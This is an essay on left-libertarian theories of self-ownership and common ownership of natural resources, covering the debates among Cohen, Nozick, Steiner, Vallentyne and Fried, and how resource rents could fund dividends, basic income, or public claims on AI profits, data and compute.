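# Left-libertarian common ownership of natural resources and claims on AI wealth

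## Self-ownership and equal claims to natural resources

Left-libertarianism is a theory of justice which holds that people fully own themselves and that natural resources belong to everyone on some egalitarian basis. Natural resources are valuable things that no person made, such as land, minerals, sunlight and radio spectrum. The philosophers Hillel Steiner, Peter Vallentyne and Michael Otsuka developed the contemporary theory, and Thomas Paine and Henry George were among their forerunners. The more familiar right-libertarianism accepts self-ownership but rejects egalitarian ownership of natural resources. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, distinguishes the two by their limits on appropriation, which means turning something unowned into private property. Right-libertarians set weak limits or none, while left-libertarians set egalitarian ones. Any left-libertarian argument for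 cash dividends or a public share of AI profits depends on what the theory's two premises mean and whether they are defensible.

### What a self-owner owns

Self-ownership means having the same full rights over one's own body and labour that an owner has over a thing, including the right not to be made to serve others. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka break full ownership into five rights. An owner may control the use of the thing, claim compensation from anyone who uses it without permission, enforce these rights, transfer them by sale, rental, gift or loan, and keep them until she agrees to give them up. A full self-owner holds the strongest set of such rights over herself that is compatible with other people holding the same kind of rights over everything else. These rights give her a right to income, so she may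 keep whatever others agree to pay for her services, provided the bargain respects their rights.

Self-ownership appeals even to people who dislike its implications. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, observed that leftists who scoff at the idea lose some of their confidence when he asks whether, if transplants were easy, the state could hold a lottery and make the losers give one eye each to the blind. Most people balk, even though good eyes are a matter of luck and a blind person needs one eye more than a sighted person needs two. But the same principle also implies, less attractively, that nobody may force a passer-by to lift a drowning child out of a puddle and that a person may sell herself into slavery.

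Self-ownership, though strong, confers no right to use anything outside one's own body. Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) note in *Libertarianism, Left and Right* that it does not even guarantee a right to breathe the air. Everything people make also comes ultimately from natural resources, which nobody made. Cohen argued that trade transfers titles but cannot create them, so every chain of legitimate trades must start with someone who took an unowned thing. Libertarian property also includes nearly unlimited rights to sell and bequeath. If the first taking was valid, any inequality that later results from voluntary exchange may not be redistributed away under libertarian rights. The rules for that first taking therefore determine how much inequality those rights permit.

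### Readings of "enough, and as good"

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people could appropriate land by working it as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. He compared this to a man who takes a good draught from a river and still leaves everyone else the whole river. Cohen reads the proviso strictly, as a demand that others keep as much to use as they had before, which hardly any appropriation of scarce land could meet.

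Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of right-libertarianism, set a much weaker condition. Under his proviso, an appropriation is legitimate if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been if the resource had stayed open to common use. Gains can make up for losses. Cohen imagines someone who fences off a common beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If every visitor prefers the clean beach at a dollar to the old beach for nothing, Nozick's proviso allows the appropriation. Nozick thought capitalism as a whole passes the same test, because private property raises output so much that even people who own nothing gain.

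Cohen replied that A's taking the land should be compared with more than continued common use. In his example, A and B live off common land, from which A draws *m* bushels of wheat a year and B draws *n*. A takes all the land and hires B for *n + p* bushels, keeping *m + q*, where *q* is larger than *p* and *p* may be zero. B has lost no wheat, so the taking satisfies Nozick's proviso. But B might have organised the work just as well, and would have received the larger gain by taking the land first. If B were the better organiser, both would have ended up richer with B as owner. B may even be the person who designs the new division of labour, at A's request and for the same wage. The proviso permits A's taking in every version, though A need contribute nothing except acting first, perhaps because B held back out of regard for A.

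Cohen did not favor a much stricter proviso either, one requiring that nobody be worse off than under any reasonable alternative. Every economic system would fail this test, since someone would always have done better under another.

One way to protect latecomers is to treat the earth as everyone's joint property, so that each person can veto its use. In the second part of his essay *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen considers two people, Able, who can work, and Infirm, who cannot. Able's ability earns him no better bargain, because he may not use the soil without Infirm's consent. Joint ownership therefore seems to protect equality, but Cohen objects that it makes Able's self-ownership empty, or "merely official". People can do virtually nothing without using some part of the world, so Able would need permission to do anything. According to Mazor and Vallentyne,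 the libertarians Jan Narveson and Murray Rothbard make the same objection, that nobody could even breathe without permission. Cohen meant the objection to count against libertarians too, because Nozick considers a worker with no property a full self-owner, even though that worker cannot produce anything without some owner's permission.

Steiner's answer, the equal-share view, removes the veto. Resources start out unowned and anyone may take some without asking, but a person leaves "enough, and as good" only if she takes no more than an equal share, measured by the value of resources in their untouched state. Someone who takes more owes the market value of the excess to those who took less. In effect, people divide economic rent, the payment for something above what it takes to bring it into use. Land is the standard case, because an owner can collect a large income from a site that nobody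 produced.

Under this rule, the first arrival gains nothing by being first. But the rule ignores differences in what people need. Mazor and Vallentyne describe a world with two people and one resource, manna, where one person is ill and needs two thirds of the stock to survive, while the other needs only a third. An equal split would leave the ill person without enough to survive. Otsuka and Vallentyne conclude that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have larger claims from the start. On their equal-opportunity view, resource shares should give people equal opportunity for well-being, so far as self-ownership allows.

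### Four people on an island

Suppose four people share an island whose land has a competitive rent of 120 a year, meaning that bidders in an open market would pay 120 to use it. Three of them can each earn 40 by their labour, over and above the rent on the land they use. The fourth cannot work. The three farm the whole island in equal parts, so each holds land worth 40 a year. (Later generations, whose claims raise problems of their own, stay out of the example.)

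By Nozick's standard the three probably owe the fourth nothing, since someone who cannot work would have got little or nothing from common land. Cohen draws the implication that people whose labour nobody wants to buy may die under Nozick's capitalism, but would have died in the state of nature anyway.

On the equal-share view, each islander has a claim to 30 of the 120 in land rent. Three of them hold 40 each, so each pays 10 to the fourth. These three also earn 40 each from labour, so they finish with 70 each and the fourth with 30. The equal-opportunity view aims to equalize how well off people end up, with money standing in here for well-being. Labour and land together bring in 240, so each islander should end up with 60. The fourth therefore gets 60 of the rent, and the others get 20 each on top of the 40 they earn.

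If the rent falls to 30 and earnings stay the same, the island's income is 150, and equality would mean 37.5 each. The fourth person gets all the rent but still has only 30, while the others keep 40 each, because self-ownership forbids taxing their labour to make up the difference.

| Income after sharing | Rent 120, equal shares | Rent 120, equal opportunity | Rent 30, equal shares | Rent 30, equal opportunity |
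|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three workers | 70 | 60 | 47.5 | 40 |
| The fourth islander | 30 | 60 | 7.5 | 30 |

That last result depends on an extra assumption about the price of land. Closing the gap would take 2.5 from each worker. Full self-ownership rules out a tax on their labour as such, but none of them can work without standing on the island, and a charge for standing there is formally a charge for land. Mazor and Vallentyne concede that a regime could respect full self-ownership and still reach complete equality, for instance by making the better off pay for permission to breathe. Vallentyne himself holds that people who appropriate owe only the competitive value of what they take, a limit that he and Mazor admit in their chapter "seems somewhat ad hoc". Otsuka would shape the rules of appropriation to promote equality unless they reduced the real freedom of the better off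 too much, so under his view each of the three workers might well owe the extra 2.5.

### Fried's two charges

In *Left-Libertarianism* (2004), the legal scholar Barbara Fried reviewed an anthology edited by Vallentyne and Steiner and criticized both premises. She first argues that self-ownership is indeterminate. She draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who showed early in the twentieth century that property is a bundle of separate entitlements, each of which burdens other people. Expanding one person's rights over their body therefore narrows someone else's. Fried thinks we cannot determine from the idea of self-ownership whether someone who blows smoke in your face from two feet away, or imitates your voice in a commercial, has interfered with your control of your body. In her view, we decide such cases on other grounds and then call the answer self-ownership.

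The step from owning one's body to owning one's labour, and then its products, seems to her to be a pun on the word "own". Herman Melville owned his mind and the paper he wrote on, but that does not settle whether others may print *Moby Dick* two hundred years later or write a parody of it. Left-libertarians and their allies also disagree about bequests, gifts, voluntary slavery and income tax. Otsuka's example of untaxable produce is clothing that a person weaves from her own hair for her own use.

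Vallentyne and colleagues replied the following year. They accept that ownership can be divided into separate rights but deny that these conflict in the way Fried supposes. The owner of a hammer may use it, but may not smash a car with it without the car owner's permission, because smashing the car also uses the car. In the same way, rights over a fist include no rights over a nose. Vallentyne and colleagues do concede some indeterminacy about what may follow a violation. The more a victim may do to enforce rights and obtain compensation, the weaker the wrongdoer's immunity against losing rights, and no single balance between the two counts as the strongest.

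The reply makes self-ownership determinate, but it also implies some very harsh verdicts. Mazor and Vallentyne imagine someone late for an appointment who jogs past pedestrians, with a slight risk of brushing against one of them. Under full self-ownership the jogging is clearly wrong, and so is almost anything else people do near one another. Vallentyne and colleagues therefore adopt a looser version. It leaves the verdict open where an incursion was very unlikely, trivial or unforeseeable, or where the act brought enormous benefits, as when someone putting out a dangerous fire sends a chip of stone flying against a stranger's hand. Self-ownership does not determine what counts as trivial or enormous, so Fried is right about borderline cases. She is less convincing about killing, maiming and forced labour, where the principle plainly has content, although she could answer that nobody needs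 a theory of ownership to condemn those. The exchange settles little about taxation. Almost all earnings rely at some point on natural resources, so what a government may take depends mostly on the second premise.

Fried's other charge, that the theory is "liberal egalitarianism in drag", targets that premise. Liberal egalitarians such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin combine individual liberties with redistribution that corrects for luck, including luck in talent. Left-libertarians say that people own their talents. Yet many of them would raise money from natural resources on the principle that the earth belongs to everyone in equal shares, then give more of it to people with less talent. Fried finds this combination "morally incoherent" and asks why the state may give people more because they lack talent if it may not take more from people because they have it.

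Steiner answers from within the theory by counting the genetic information that people inherit as a natural resource, which makes compensation for bad genes part of equal shares. Fried had anticipated this answer and thought it left self-ownership with very little to cover. Left-libertarians of Otsuka's and Vallentyne's kind accept the charge, and the joint reply calls them "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians", though of a distinct kind. Rawls starts from the fair division of what people produce together, while left-libertarians start from how anyone comes to own the materials, where they think the case for equality is stronger. A talented worker can plausibly claim a larger part of the product because she contributed more to it, but it is much harder to see why talent should entitle her to more of the unowned earth. Since territory is itself a natural resource, the claims also extend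 across borders, whereas Rawls confined his strongest principles to a single society.

Fried stood by both charges in *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005) and again in *Facing Up to Scarcity* (2020), which argues that left-libertarians reach their egalitarian results only through strained readings of self-ownership and of Locke's proviso. The island example suggests that each side is right about different circumstances. With a rent of 120, the equal-opportunity view produces the equality that a liberal egalitarian might have imposed directly. Fried predicted in her review that the egalitarian aims would overwhelm the libertarian constraints where external resources are valuable enough. With a rent of 30, the theories lead to different results, because a follower of Rawls or Dworkin could tax the workers' 40 and Vallentyne could not. The label therefore marks a real difference, but one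 that affects the outcome only when rents are small relative to the gaps in what people can earn.

### Whether the premises fit together

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, accepts neither Otsuka's conclusion nor self-ownership itself. He argues first that the two premises conflict more than Otsuka admits. A person could have a formal right to use her mind and body as she likes and still have no right to stand anywhere. Anyone who values self-ownership presumably also wants wide freedom to live as one chooses, and that takes resources. Under Otsuka's rule, people may appropriate more than they need for bare survival only if everyone ends up with equal opportunity for welfare. The abler a person is, the less she may take, unless she helps the less able to the required extent. Arneson thinks such a rule comes too close to discriminating against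 people for their native traits.

Otsuka argues in defence that substantial freedom and equal world ownership can coexist in some circumstances. Arneson agrees, but answers that they cannot in others, and that a theory which then puts equality first can no longer be called libertarian. Suppose the fourth islander needed very labour-intensive care to live as well as the others. The workers might then have to spend most of their effort on the fourth's behalf as a condition of using the land at all. Otsuka's allowance for the real freedom of the better off would limit these demands at some point, but the fourth would then be left worse off than the others.

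Arneson's second argument is that even the formal version of self-ownership is extreme. Mazor and Vallentyne report two of his cases. In one, a child is drowning in a puddle and nobody may be forced to rescue the child. In the other, he asks why a painless taking of a little blood should matter more than a very large gain in equality. They leave the question about blood open. On the drowning child, they cite Nozick's point that a principle permitting forced help might also permit the removal of spare eyes. This point shows less than it seems to, because people can reject such removal without accepting self-ownership. Cohen, who used the eye lottery to win sympathy for self-ownership, noted that people can reject the lottery on other grounds, such as the view that two good eyes are a basic need. Vallentyne and colleagues say that every principle has some unwelcome implications and that, on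 balance, a loose form of full self-ownership comes out ahead. They leave that balancing for another occasion and do not claim to have refuted critics of this sort.

In 2004, the political philosopher Mathias Risse raised the related doubt that the two premises may be logically compatible and still lack a common foundation. Arneson illustrates the difference between consistency and coherence with a husband who thinks that his wife must be faithful but that he need not be. The husband does not contradict himself, but his position is incoherent without some rationale for the double standard. In their reply to Fried, Vallentyne and colleagues grant that their premises may rest on separate considerations and see no reason to require a common foundation. They argue that agents direct their own lives and have full moral standing, while land and minerals have none, so it is unsurprising that different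 rules apply to the two.

Cohen had supplied something like the missing rationale. The fact that an arm is mine is at least a presumptive reason to let me decide what happens to it. No one has such a tie to a particular stretch of raw land, so no one begins with a better claim to it than anyone else. This explains why the rules for people and for land should differ, but it does not show that the rule for land should be equality of value, let alone equality of opportunity for well-being.

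Narveson challenges that gap from the right. He holds that if resources are unowned, nobody has a prior claim for the first taker to violate, and there are no moral limits on appropriation. He also traces the whole value of resources to human activity, a claim that Mazor and Vallentyne report as disputed. In an exchange with Vallentyne, he asked whether an egalitarian proviso could rest on negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson*, answered that it could, in the sense that left-libertarian rights are compatible with the greatest equal negative liberty for all. But he added that radical right-libertarian rights are compatible with it too, and that the hard part is justifying one set of rights over the other.

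Fried's point about burdens helps Vallentyne here, though she made it against both left- and right-libertarians. Someone who fences a field exercises a freedom, but she also puts everyone else under a duty to keep off land they could walk on the day before. She needed no permission to use the field because it was unowned, but that doesn't explain why others must now stay out. Narveson has to justify that duty, and Vallentyne has to justify the particular price he would attach to it, which he cannot do by appealing to liberty alone.

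## From resource shares to citizen dividends and basic income

Vallentyne prices private land at its competitive rent. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* (Tideman and Vallentyne 2001) bases a system of payments on this price. Whoever takes possession of a resource keeps it and everything she makes from it, pays its rent into a fund, and draws from the fund like everyone else.

On the island with a total rent of 120, each of the three farmers would pay 40 into the fund and all four islanders would receive 30 each, the same outcome as under direct compensation. But a fund can also work among millions of strangers, and if a field becomes more valuable, its rent rises and the land doesn't have to be redivided.

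Converting resource shares into cash assumes that people have a claim to the value of resources but no say in how others use them. Tideman and Vallentyne defend this by arguing that someone who appropriates a resource can seldom reach everyone concerned, let alone get their consent. They see no need for consent even where she could get it, as long as she pays the others properly. A community can therefore keep a valley wild only by claiming it and paying the rent that a mining company would have offered.

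### Paine and George

In *Agrarian Justice Opposed to Agrarian Law, and to Agrarian Monopoly* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed a fund of this kind that would pay every person fifteen pounds at age twenty-one and ten pounds a year from age fifty. He thought that farmers own their improvements but not the earth beneath them, so owners of cultivated land owe the community a "ground-rent". The payments would go to rich and poor alike, as compensation for the natural inheritance they had lost to private landowners. According to the introduction to Earth Sharing Devon's 2020 edition, people with disabilities would also have received the annual pension.

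Paine meant to collect the rent once in a generation, by taking a tenth of each estate when its owner died. This charge falls on personal property as well as land. He justified including personal property by saying that nobody can accumulate wealth without the help of society, so the wealthy owe some of it back. This argument differs from the one about land, and left-libertarians have reason to resist it, because someone who owns her labour and has paid for everything she used can reply that she owes nothing more.

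Henry George, the American writer whose *Progress and Poverty* appeared in 1879, wanted an annual tax on the value of land, but not on buildings or wages. Owners would keep their titles while the state collected the rent. Another advantage of this tax is that people cannot respond to it by producing less land. George expected the revenue mainly to replace other taxes and fund public services, so he is more a source for left-libertarians' tax than for their dividend. Tideman and Vallentyne call their position Georgist because the amount an owner owes depends only on the value of what she claims, not on her talents or how much other people need the money.

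### What Steiner's Global Fund would collect

In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) argues that everyone in the world has an equal claim on a single fund. Like most libertarians, he denies that people have a basic right to assistance. He sees the payment as redress from people who keep more than an equal share.

Land and minerals are the most obvious source of money. In *The Global Fund*, Steiner (2011) holds states liable, as owners of the world's sites, for the full unimproved value of those sites, which is their market value minus whatever human effort has added. An oilfield that would sell for $10 billion, including wells and pipelines worth $4 billion, would count for $6 billion. Steiner's reason is that no person produced the site.

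In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner counts the estates of the dead among the resources to be shared. He holds that a right is something its holder can enforce or waive, which a dead person cannot do. An executor therefore owes nothing to the person who wrote the will, and the estate has no owner, like unclaimed land. The argument covers only what people still own when they die. Since living owners may give their property away, a rich family could keep its wealth by handing everything over the week before a death. Tideman accepts untaxed gifts of things people have made, while Vallentyne denies that anyone has a right to make such gifts.

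The third source, genetic endowments, comes from a puzzle about self-ownership. If people own what they make, and parents make children, Steiner has to explain why parents don't own their children. He answers that parents use genetic information they did not make, which descends through the germ line from creatures that were not persons. The rules for natural resources therefore restrict parental rights, which can expire when the child grows up. By the same reasoning, parents owe the fund the value of the genetic information they appropriate when they conceive.

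This tax transfers money from parents of genetically fortunate children to parents of unfortunate ones. Steiner prefers it to a tax on ability because abilities also reflect years of effort by parents and teachers, and because a tax on ability would force talented people to use their talents. His tax would leave a brilliant brain surgeon free to give up her job and write mediocre poetry. But it is hard to see how an assessor would calculate the tax, since nobody bids for an embryo's genome the way bidders set the competitive rent of a site.

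### A grant at the start of life or a regular income

The fund's payments are unconditional because a landowner who has taken too much owes the others their share whether or not they work or are poor. This brings Steiner close to a basic income, which Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013), in *Basic Income*, define as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no duty to do anything in return. Yet Steiner prefers a single capital grant at the start of adult life. A grant lets people decide when to spend their share and what risks to take with it, and he regards regular payments as paternalistic.

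Justifying a regular income instead of the grant takes a further argument. One possible argument is that claims to resources are only temporary. Tideman and Vallentyne assume this because of difficulties involving later generations, so appropriators in their system owe rent every year instead of buying land outright. Yearly rent suits yearly payments but doesn't require them, since the fund could give each year's rent to the people who turn twenty-one that year.

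Another possible reason for paying in instalments is to protect people from their younger selves, since someone who loses the whole grant at twenty-two has none of it left at fifty. Steiner can answer that a cautious person can use the grant to buy an annuity, whereas someone with only a monthly income may be unable to borrow against it. Tideman's version of self-ownership offers a less paternalistic reason for instalments. He denies that people can sign away their future labour, and he and Vallentyne explain this by treating the owner as a person at a particular stage of life. If a woman at fifty is a separate claimant from the same woman at twenty-one, the younger has no right to spend the older one's share. Tideman and Vallentyne do not apply this idea to the timing of payments, and Vallentyne could not, because he thinks people may even sell themselves into slavery.

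### Jobs as shared assets

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, the best-known defender of basic income, starts from a much larger stock of common wealth. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that justice requires the highest basic income a society can sustain, and he counts scarce jobs among the assets to share. If a job pays 50,000 a year and an equally able unemployed person would do it for 35,000, the 15,000 difference is a rent that the employee receives because she holds the job. Such gaps persist even in competitive markets, because employers often have reasons to pay more than the wage at which everyone who wanted a job would find one.

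In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) extend the point to most income in rich countries, which they regard as rents or gifts that people capture very unequally through their work. Much of it comes from the ingenuity of earlier generations. Two of their critics, Robert van der Veen and Loek Groot, would estimate the rent in each type of job by holding something like a separate auction for it. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think it far simpler to fund the basic income at the highest sustainable level and accept whatever net wages result.

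Van Parijs's treatment of jobs as shared assets goes well beyond common ownership of natural resources. An employer creates a job and offers it on terms that a worker accepts, and a full self-owner may keep what others agree to pay her. Tideman and Vallentyne do not count Van Parijs as a Georgist libertarian because he would charge people for every external asset they have received, whether or not anyone made it. The same distinction applies to ordinary basic income proposals. Widerquist and colleagues illustrate theirs with a payment of $6,000 a year and an income tax of one third, so someone who earns $30,000 pays $10,000 in tax and ends up with $26,000. A follower of Steiner could accept the payment but reject the tax, because it falls on earnings rather than natural resources.

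Critics also object that Van Parijs's larger fund would let able-bodied people live off the work of others. Van Parijs argued in 1991 that even surfers who choose not to work should receive an income. David Piachaud, a professor of social policy, objected that this ignores the difference between choosing not to work and failing to find a job. BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, published a defence of Van Parijs. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that reciprocity should govern joint ventures, such as preparing a family meal, but that the distribution of what people bring to those ventures is a matter of equal opportunity. They grant that the boundary between the two needs refining.

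Steiner seems better placed, because his fund contains rent and not wages. But in a chapter of Widerquist and colleagues' anthology, the philosopher Gijs Van Donselaar argues that equal resource shares can themselves cause exploitation. An islander who could farm but would rather not would still collect 30 a year from people who would have had the land to themselves if he had never been born. A left-libertarian has to answer that the others never had a right to his share, and that paying an idle person for his share is no different in principle from paying anyone else for theirs. People sympathetic to the surfer objection probably won't accept this, because they doubt that a person who makes no use of the land has a share to sell.

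### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid dividends from its oil wealth since 1982, six years after voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund (Fortune, 2025). The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related lease income to go into the fund. Managers invest the money, and the legislature may spend the earnings but not the principal. The fund now holds $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents.

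The dividend is much smaller than these sums suggest. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) puts the latest payment at $1,200, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 from unexpectedly high oil revenue (Juneau Independent, 2026). The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, the lowest in the programme's history after adjusting for inflation.

Politics accounts for much of this. Since 2017, legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Fortune reports that residents would have received about $3,800 each in 2025 under the old formula. Budget records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division show that the $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state in its latest reported year. The rest helps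 pay for public services in a state without an income tax, and this spending is closer to George's use of rent than to Steiner's.

Left-libertarians think a resource share belongs to the recipient before any budget exists, so it would not depend on a legislature's annual decision, as Alaska's dividend does. Alaska's dividends also come from investments, which the state bought with royalties it received as owner of the oil. Still, the programme shows that a government can turn resource income into equal cash payments and keep paying them for decades. It also shows how easily other public spending can displace those payments.

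### What a world dividend would pay

The size of a global dividend depends on what counts as rent. Our World in Data's *Total natural resource rents* (2026) describes the World Bank's method, which subtracts the average cost of producing a commodity from its price and multiplies the result by the quantity extracted. The total covers oil, gas, coal, minerals and forests, but not land, which was the main resource for Paine and George. The series ends in 2021.

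If world output is about $14,000 per person, each one per cent of it would pay everyone $140 a year. IndexMundi's *World*, a compilation of World Bank figures, reports coal rents of 0.18 per cent of output in 2019, enough for about $25 each. If all five commodities came to 3 per cent, which is plausible for an ordinary year, the dividend would be $420. Matching Alaska's $1,000 would take a little over 7 per cent of output. The payment would also be unsteady, since coal rents alone rose from 0.045 per cent in 1994 to 0.82 per cent in 2008. Saving royalties and spending the returns, as Alaska does, is one way to smooth such swings.

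Nobody in a rich country could live on $420 a year. But a dollar buys two or three times as much in many poor countries as in the United States, so the payment there would come close to the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day at US prices. Land rents and estates would add to it, perhaps a great deal, but nothing in left-libertarian theory guarantees that the total would be enough. Tideman and Vallentyne say explicitly that nobody owes more because others are in need. Resource rents could finance what Widerquist and colleagues call a partial basic income, but a full one that covers basic needs everywhere would probably require Van Parijs's wider tax base, and therefore a tax on labour.

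### National funds and global claims

Another left-libertarian objection to Alaska's fund is that, if no one made the oil, Alaskans have no better claim to it than people in Malawi. Tideman and Vallentyne reject national ownership because it would give people born in resource-poor countries a smaller share for no good reason. Dividing the fund's $91.9 billion among all of humanity would give each person a one-time payment of about $11.

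On this view, a national dividend can be just. Under equal shares, a country whose resources are worth no more per person than the world average owes nothing on balance and may distribute the rent among its citizens. A country with more than that pays its citizens partly with rent owed to people in other countries. No global fund exists to receive the excess, and Tideman and Vallentyne leave open whom to pay where a government is corrupt or absent. In the meantime, a national dividend at least keeps the first private owner from taking everything, which makes it preferable to private appropriation but doesn't justify excluding foreigners.

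In *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011), the philosopher Paula Casal criticizes the tax itself and compares Steiner's fund with Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend, a flat tax on resource use that would pay for ending world poverty. She would tax either use or ownership, at progressive rates where possible, and give priority to the worse off. In *Allowing the Poor to Share the Earth* (2011), Pogge presents his plan as a modest step that people with different theories of justice could accept, so it does not depend on left-libertarian premises.

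Steiner replied to Casal that a tax on use would reduce what his own tax on ownership collects. If a mine would rent for 100 and a government charges 20 for extracting the ore, bidders will offer only 80 for the mine, so total revenue is no higher. This undercuts the revenue argument for a use tax, but such a tax can also discourage people from extracting and burning resources. Under a tax on ownership alone, a state owes as much for a forest it preserves as for one it fells, and it may have to fell the preserved forest to pay. In the prologue to *Un reparto más justo del planeta* (2016), by Casal, Pogge and Steiner, the jurist Roberto Gargarella reports that Steiner accepts extra measures such as pollution quotas to address environmental concerns.

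Gargarella also describes an objection, shared by Casal and Pogge, that poorer owners would live in fear of being unable to pay for the land they occupy. But each of them would receive an equal share from the fund, so only those on land worth more than that share would lose on balance. This helps a peasant on poor soil more than a pensioner who has lithium discovered under their home.

### Equal cash and unequal need

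An equal dividend gives the same amount to a healthy person and to someone who needs constant care. Steiner's genetic tax corrects for some of this, but the money goes to parents, and he suggests only tentatively that parents who fail to spend it on a child's abilities may owe the grown child compensation. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would provide part of the basic income in kind. They ask how much of the basic income people would want as free or subsidized health care and education if they had no other income and did not know their own characteristics.

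Vallentyne answers the objection by dividing the rent unequally. He and Tideman list disadvantages that could entitle people to a larger share, including false beliefs about disease absorbed in childhood, neighbours who do not trust one another, and a home region that is costly to leave. But if he is right, resource rents should finance something closer to disability benefits and transfers to poor countries, and an equal citizen dividend would be justified only where officials cannot tell who is worse off through no fault of their own.

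## Public claims on AI profits, data and compute

An AI company buys land, electricity and chips, hires engineers, trains its models on the writing and pictures of millions of people, and sells access to the result. Suppose it takes in 100 a year. Of this, 40 covers wages and equipment, 20 is the normal return investors required to put in their money, 5 is rent on natural resources, and 35 is profit above the normal return. A left-libertarian who relies only on the theory's two premises can claim the 5 for the public. Anyone who wants the public to have more needs an argument about the 35, or a reason to take what people earned by working and investing.

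### Land, power and chips

Data centres occupy land, use fuel, sunlight and water, and contain mined metals. Nobody made these natural resources, so whoever appropriates them owes their competitive rent. This rent is far less than a company's bills for land and power, because most of an electricity bill pays for turbines, cables and the people who run them. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) list other resources whose rents may matter more as AI spreads, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and deposits of rare earths. They warn that the supply of some of these only looks fixed, since companies can find new deposits if they spend enough on exploration.

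Chips and data centres, which make up most of compute, are products of labour and earlier investment. On the strict view, a company that bought its chips from willing sellers owes nothing more, however much it earns with them, provided someone has paid the rent on the raw materials. Korinek and Lockwood also advise against relying on compute taxes while humans still do most of the consuming, but their reason is that companies can always build more compute, and a tax on its normal return would lead them to build less.

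They prefer taxes on AI services that people buy for their own use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) develops one version, a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Business customers would be exempt. Governments would collect the tax where people use the model, so countries without data centres would get revenue too. The paper justifies the tax by the concern that automation will shrink the tax base and lower living standards. It doesn't claim that the public owns the tokens, and a left-libertarian would see the surcharge as a tax on a voluntary sale.

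The strict claim could miss most of the income in an automated economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will go to physical capital such as compute and robots. Their model does not treat land or minerals separately, however. Korinek and Lockwood do include such resources, in a model where output is *Y = AK^γF^(1−γ)*, *A* is productivity, *K* is machines and *F* is whatever nobody can produce more of. In a competitive market the owners of *F* receive a share 1 − *γ* of output, no matter how many machines there are. That share is 5% if *γ* is 0.95 and 30% if *γ* is 0.7. If robots can build more robots cheaply, sites and ores may become the scarce inputs, and the common fund would then grow without any change in its rules.

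Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems themselves own the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Taxing compute then becomes important, and in their simplest model the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 per cent. Left-libertarians might go further and argue that if such a system is not a person, it can hold no rights, so its chips have no owner and are open to common claims. Steiner makes a similar argument about the estates of the dead.

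### Training data and inherited knowledge

Living people made much of the data that companies use for training. Whether the companies owe them anything depends on whether a writer owns her words as well as the paper, and self-ownership doesn't settle that, as Fried's example of *Moby Dick* showed. But if writers do own their words, each has a separate claim. A company that trains on a novel without permission would then be like someone who borrows a farmer's tractor without asking, and who owes the farmer but not the neighbours. An equal dividend would pay the novelist the same amount as someone who had written nothing.

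Steiner's rule about estates could add to the fund any copyrights that authors still held when they died. But most older writing is already free for anyone to use, as is most of what humanity has learned, and the proviso makes it hard to justify charging for this material. When a company copies *On the Origin of Species*, everybody else still has the book, whereas the man drinking from the river in Locke's example took at least some water. Nobody needs to bid for the book, so its competitive rent is zero.

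AI companies might still leave less for others in two ways. Jai Vipra (2024), in *AI automation is enclosure*, notes that sites such as Reddit and Twitter have restricted data mining since companies began training on their contents. A company that starts now cannot gather what the first ones gathered freely, although the sites imposed the restrictions. Vipra also notes that models trained on the output of other models get worse. If so, companies that fill the web with generated text make it less useful as training material for those who come later. Either point could support a claim for compensation, but only for the loss, which may be a small part of what the data is worth to the company.

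A larger claim on inherited knowledge needs the premise that people can owe something for a benefit even when taking it leaves nobody with less. Van Parijs provides such a premise by treating earlier generations' ingenuity as a gift. Human rights law may provide another. *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy* (Lamchek, 2025) assesses data taxes against the right to science, which concerns everyone's share in the benefits of scientific progress. Neither premise follows from self-ownership and common ownership of natural resources.

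### Vipra's data rent

Vipra's article in *European Law Open* (December 2024) applies Paine's argument about land to AI. It compares AI companies to the landowners who fenced England's common fields. Vipra says the companies are enclosing "economically relevant intellectual capacity", meaning people's ability to earn a living by thinking. This capacity takes the place of the land on which Paine's farmers owed a ground-rent. Vipra argues that if AI does most mental work more cheaply than people can, nobody will hire people to do it, and that because the technology can't be undone, the companies should pay humanity for what they have taken.

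Under Vipra's proposal, AI companies would pay a tax on each gigabyte of training data, and the money would finance a basic income. Vipra chooses data over compute because nearly everyone contributes data, while a few companies and countries produce the chips. Officials could estimate the amount of data from the computing power used in training. A company would owe the tax even in years when it made a loss. Vipra grants that data is only a stand-in for intellectual capacity, and a poor one if companies learn to train good models on little data.

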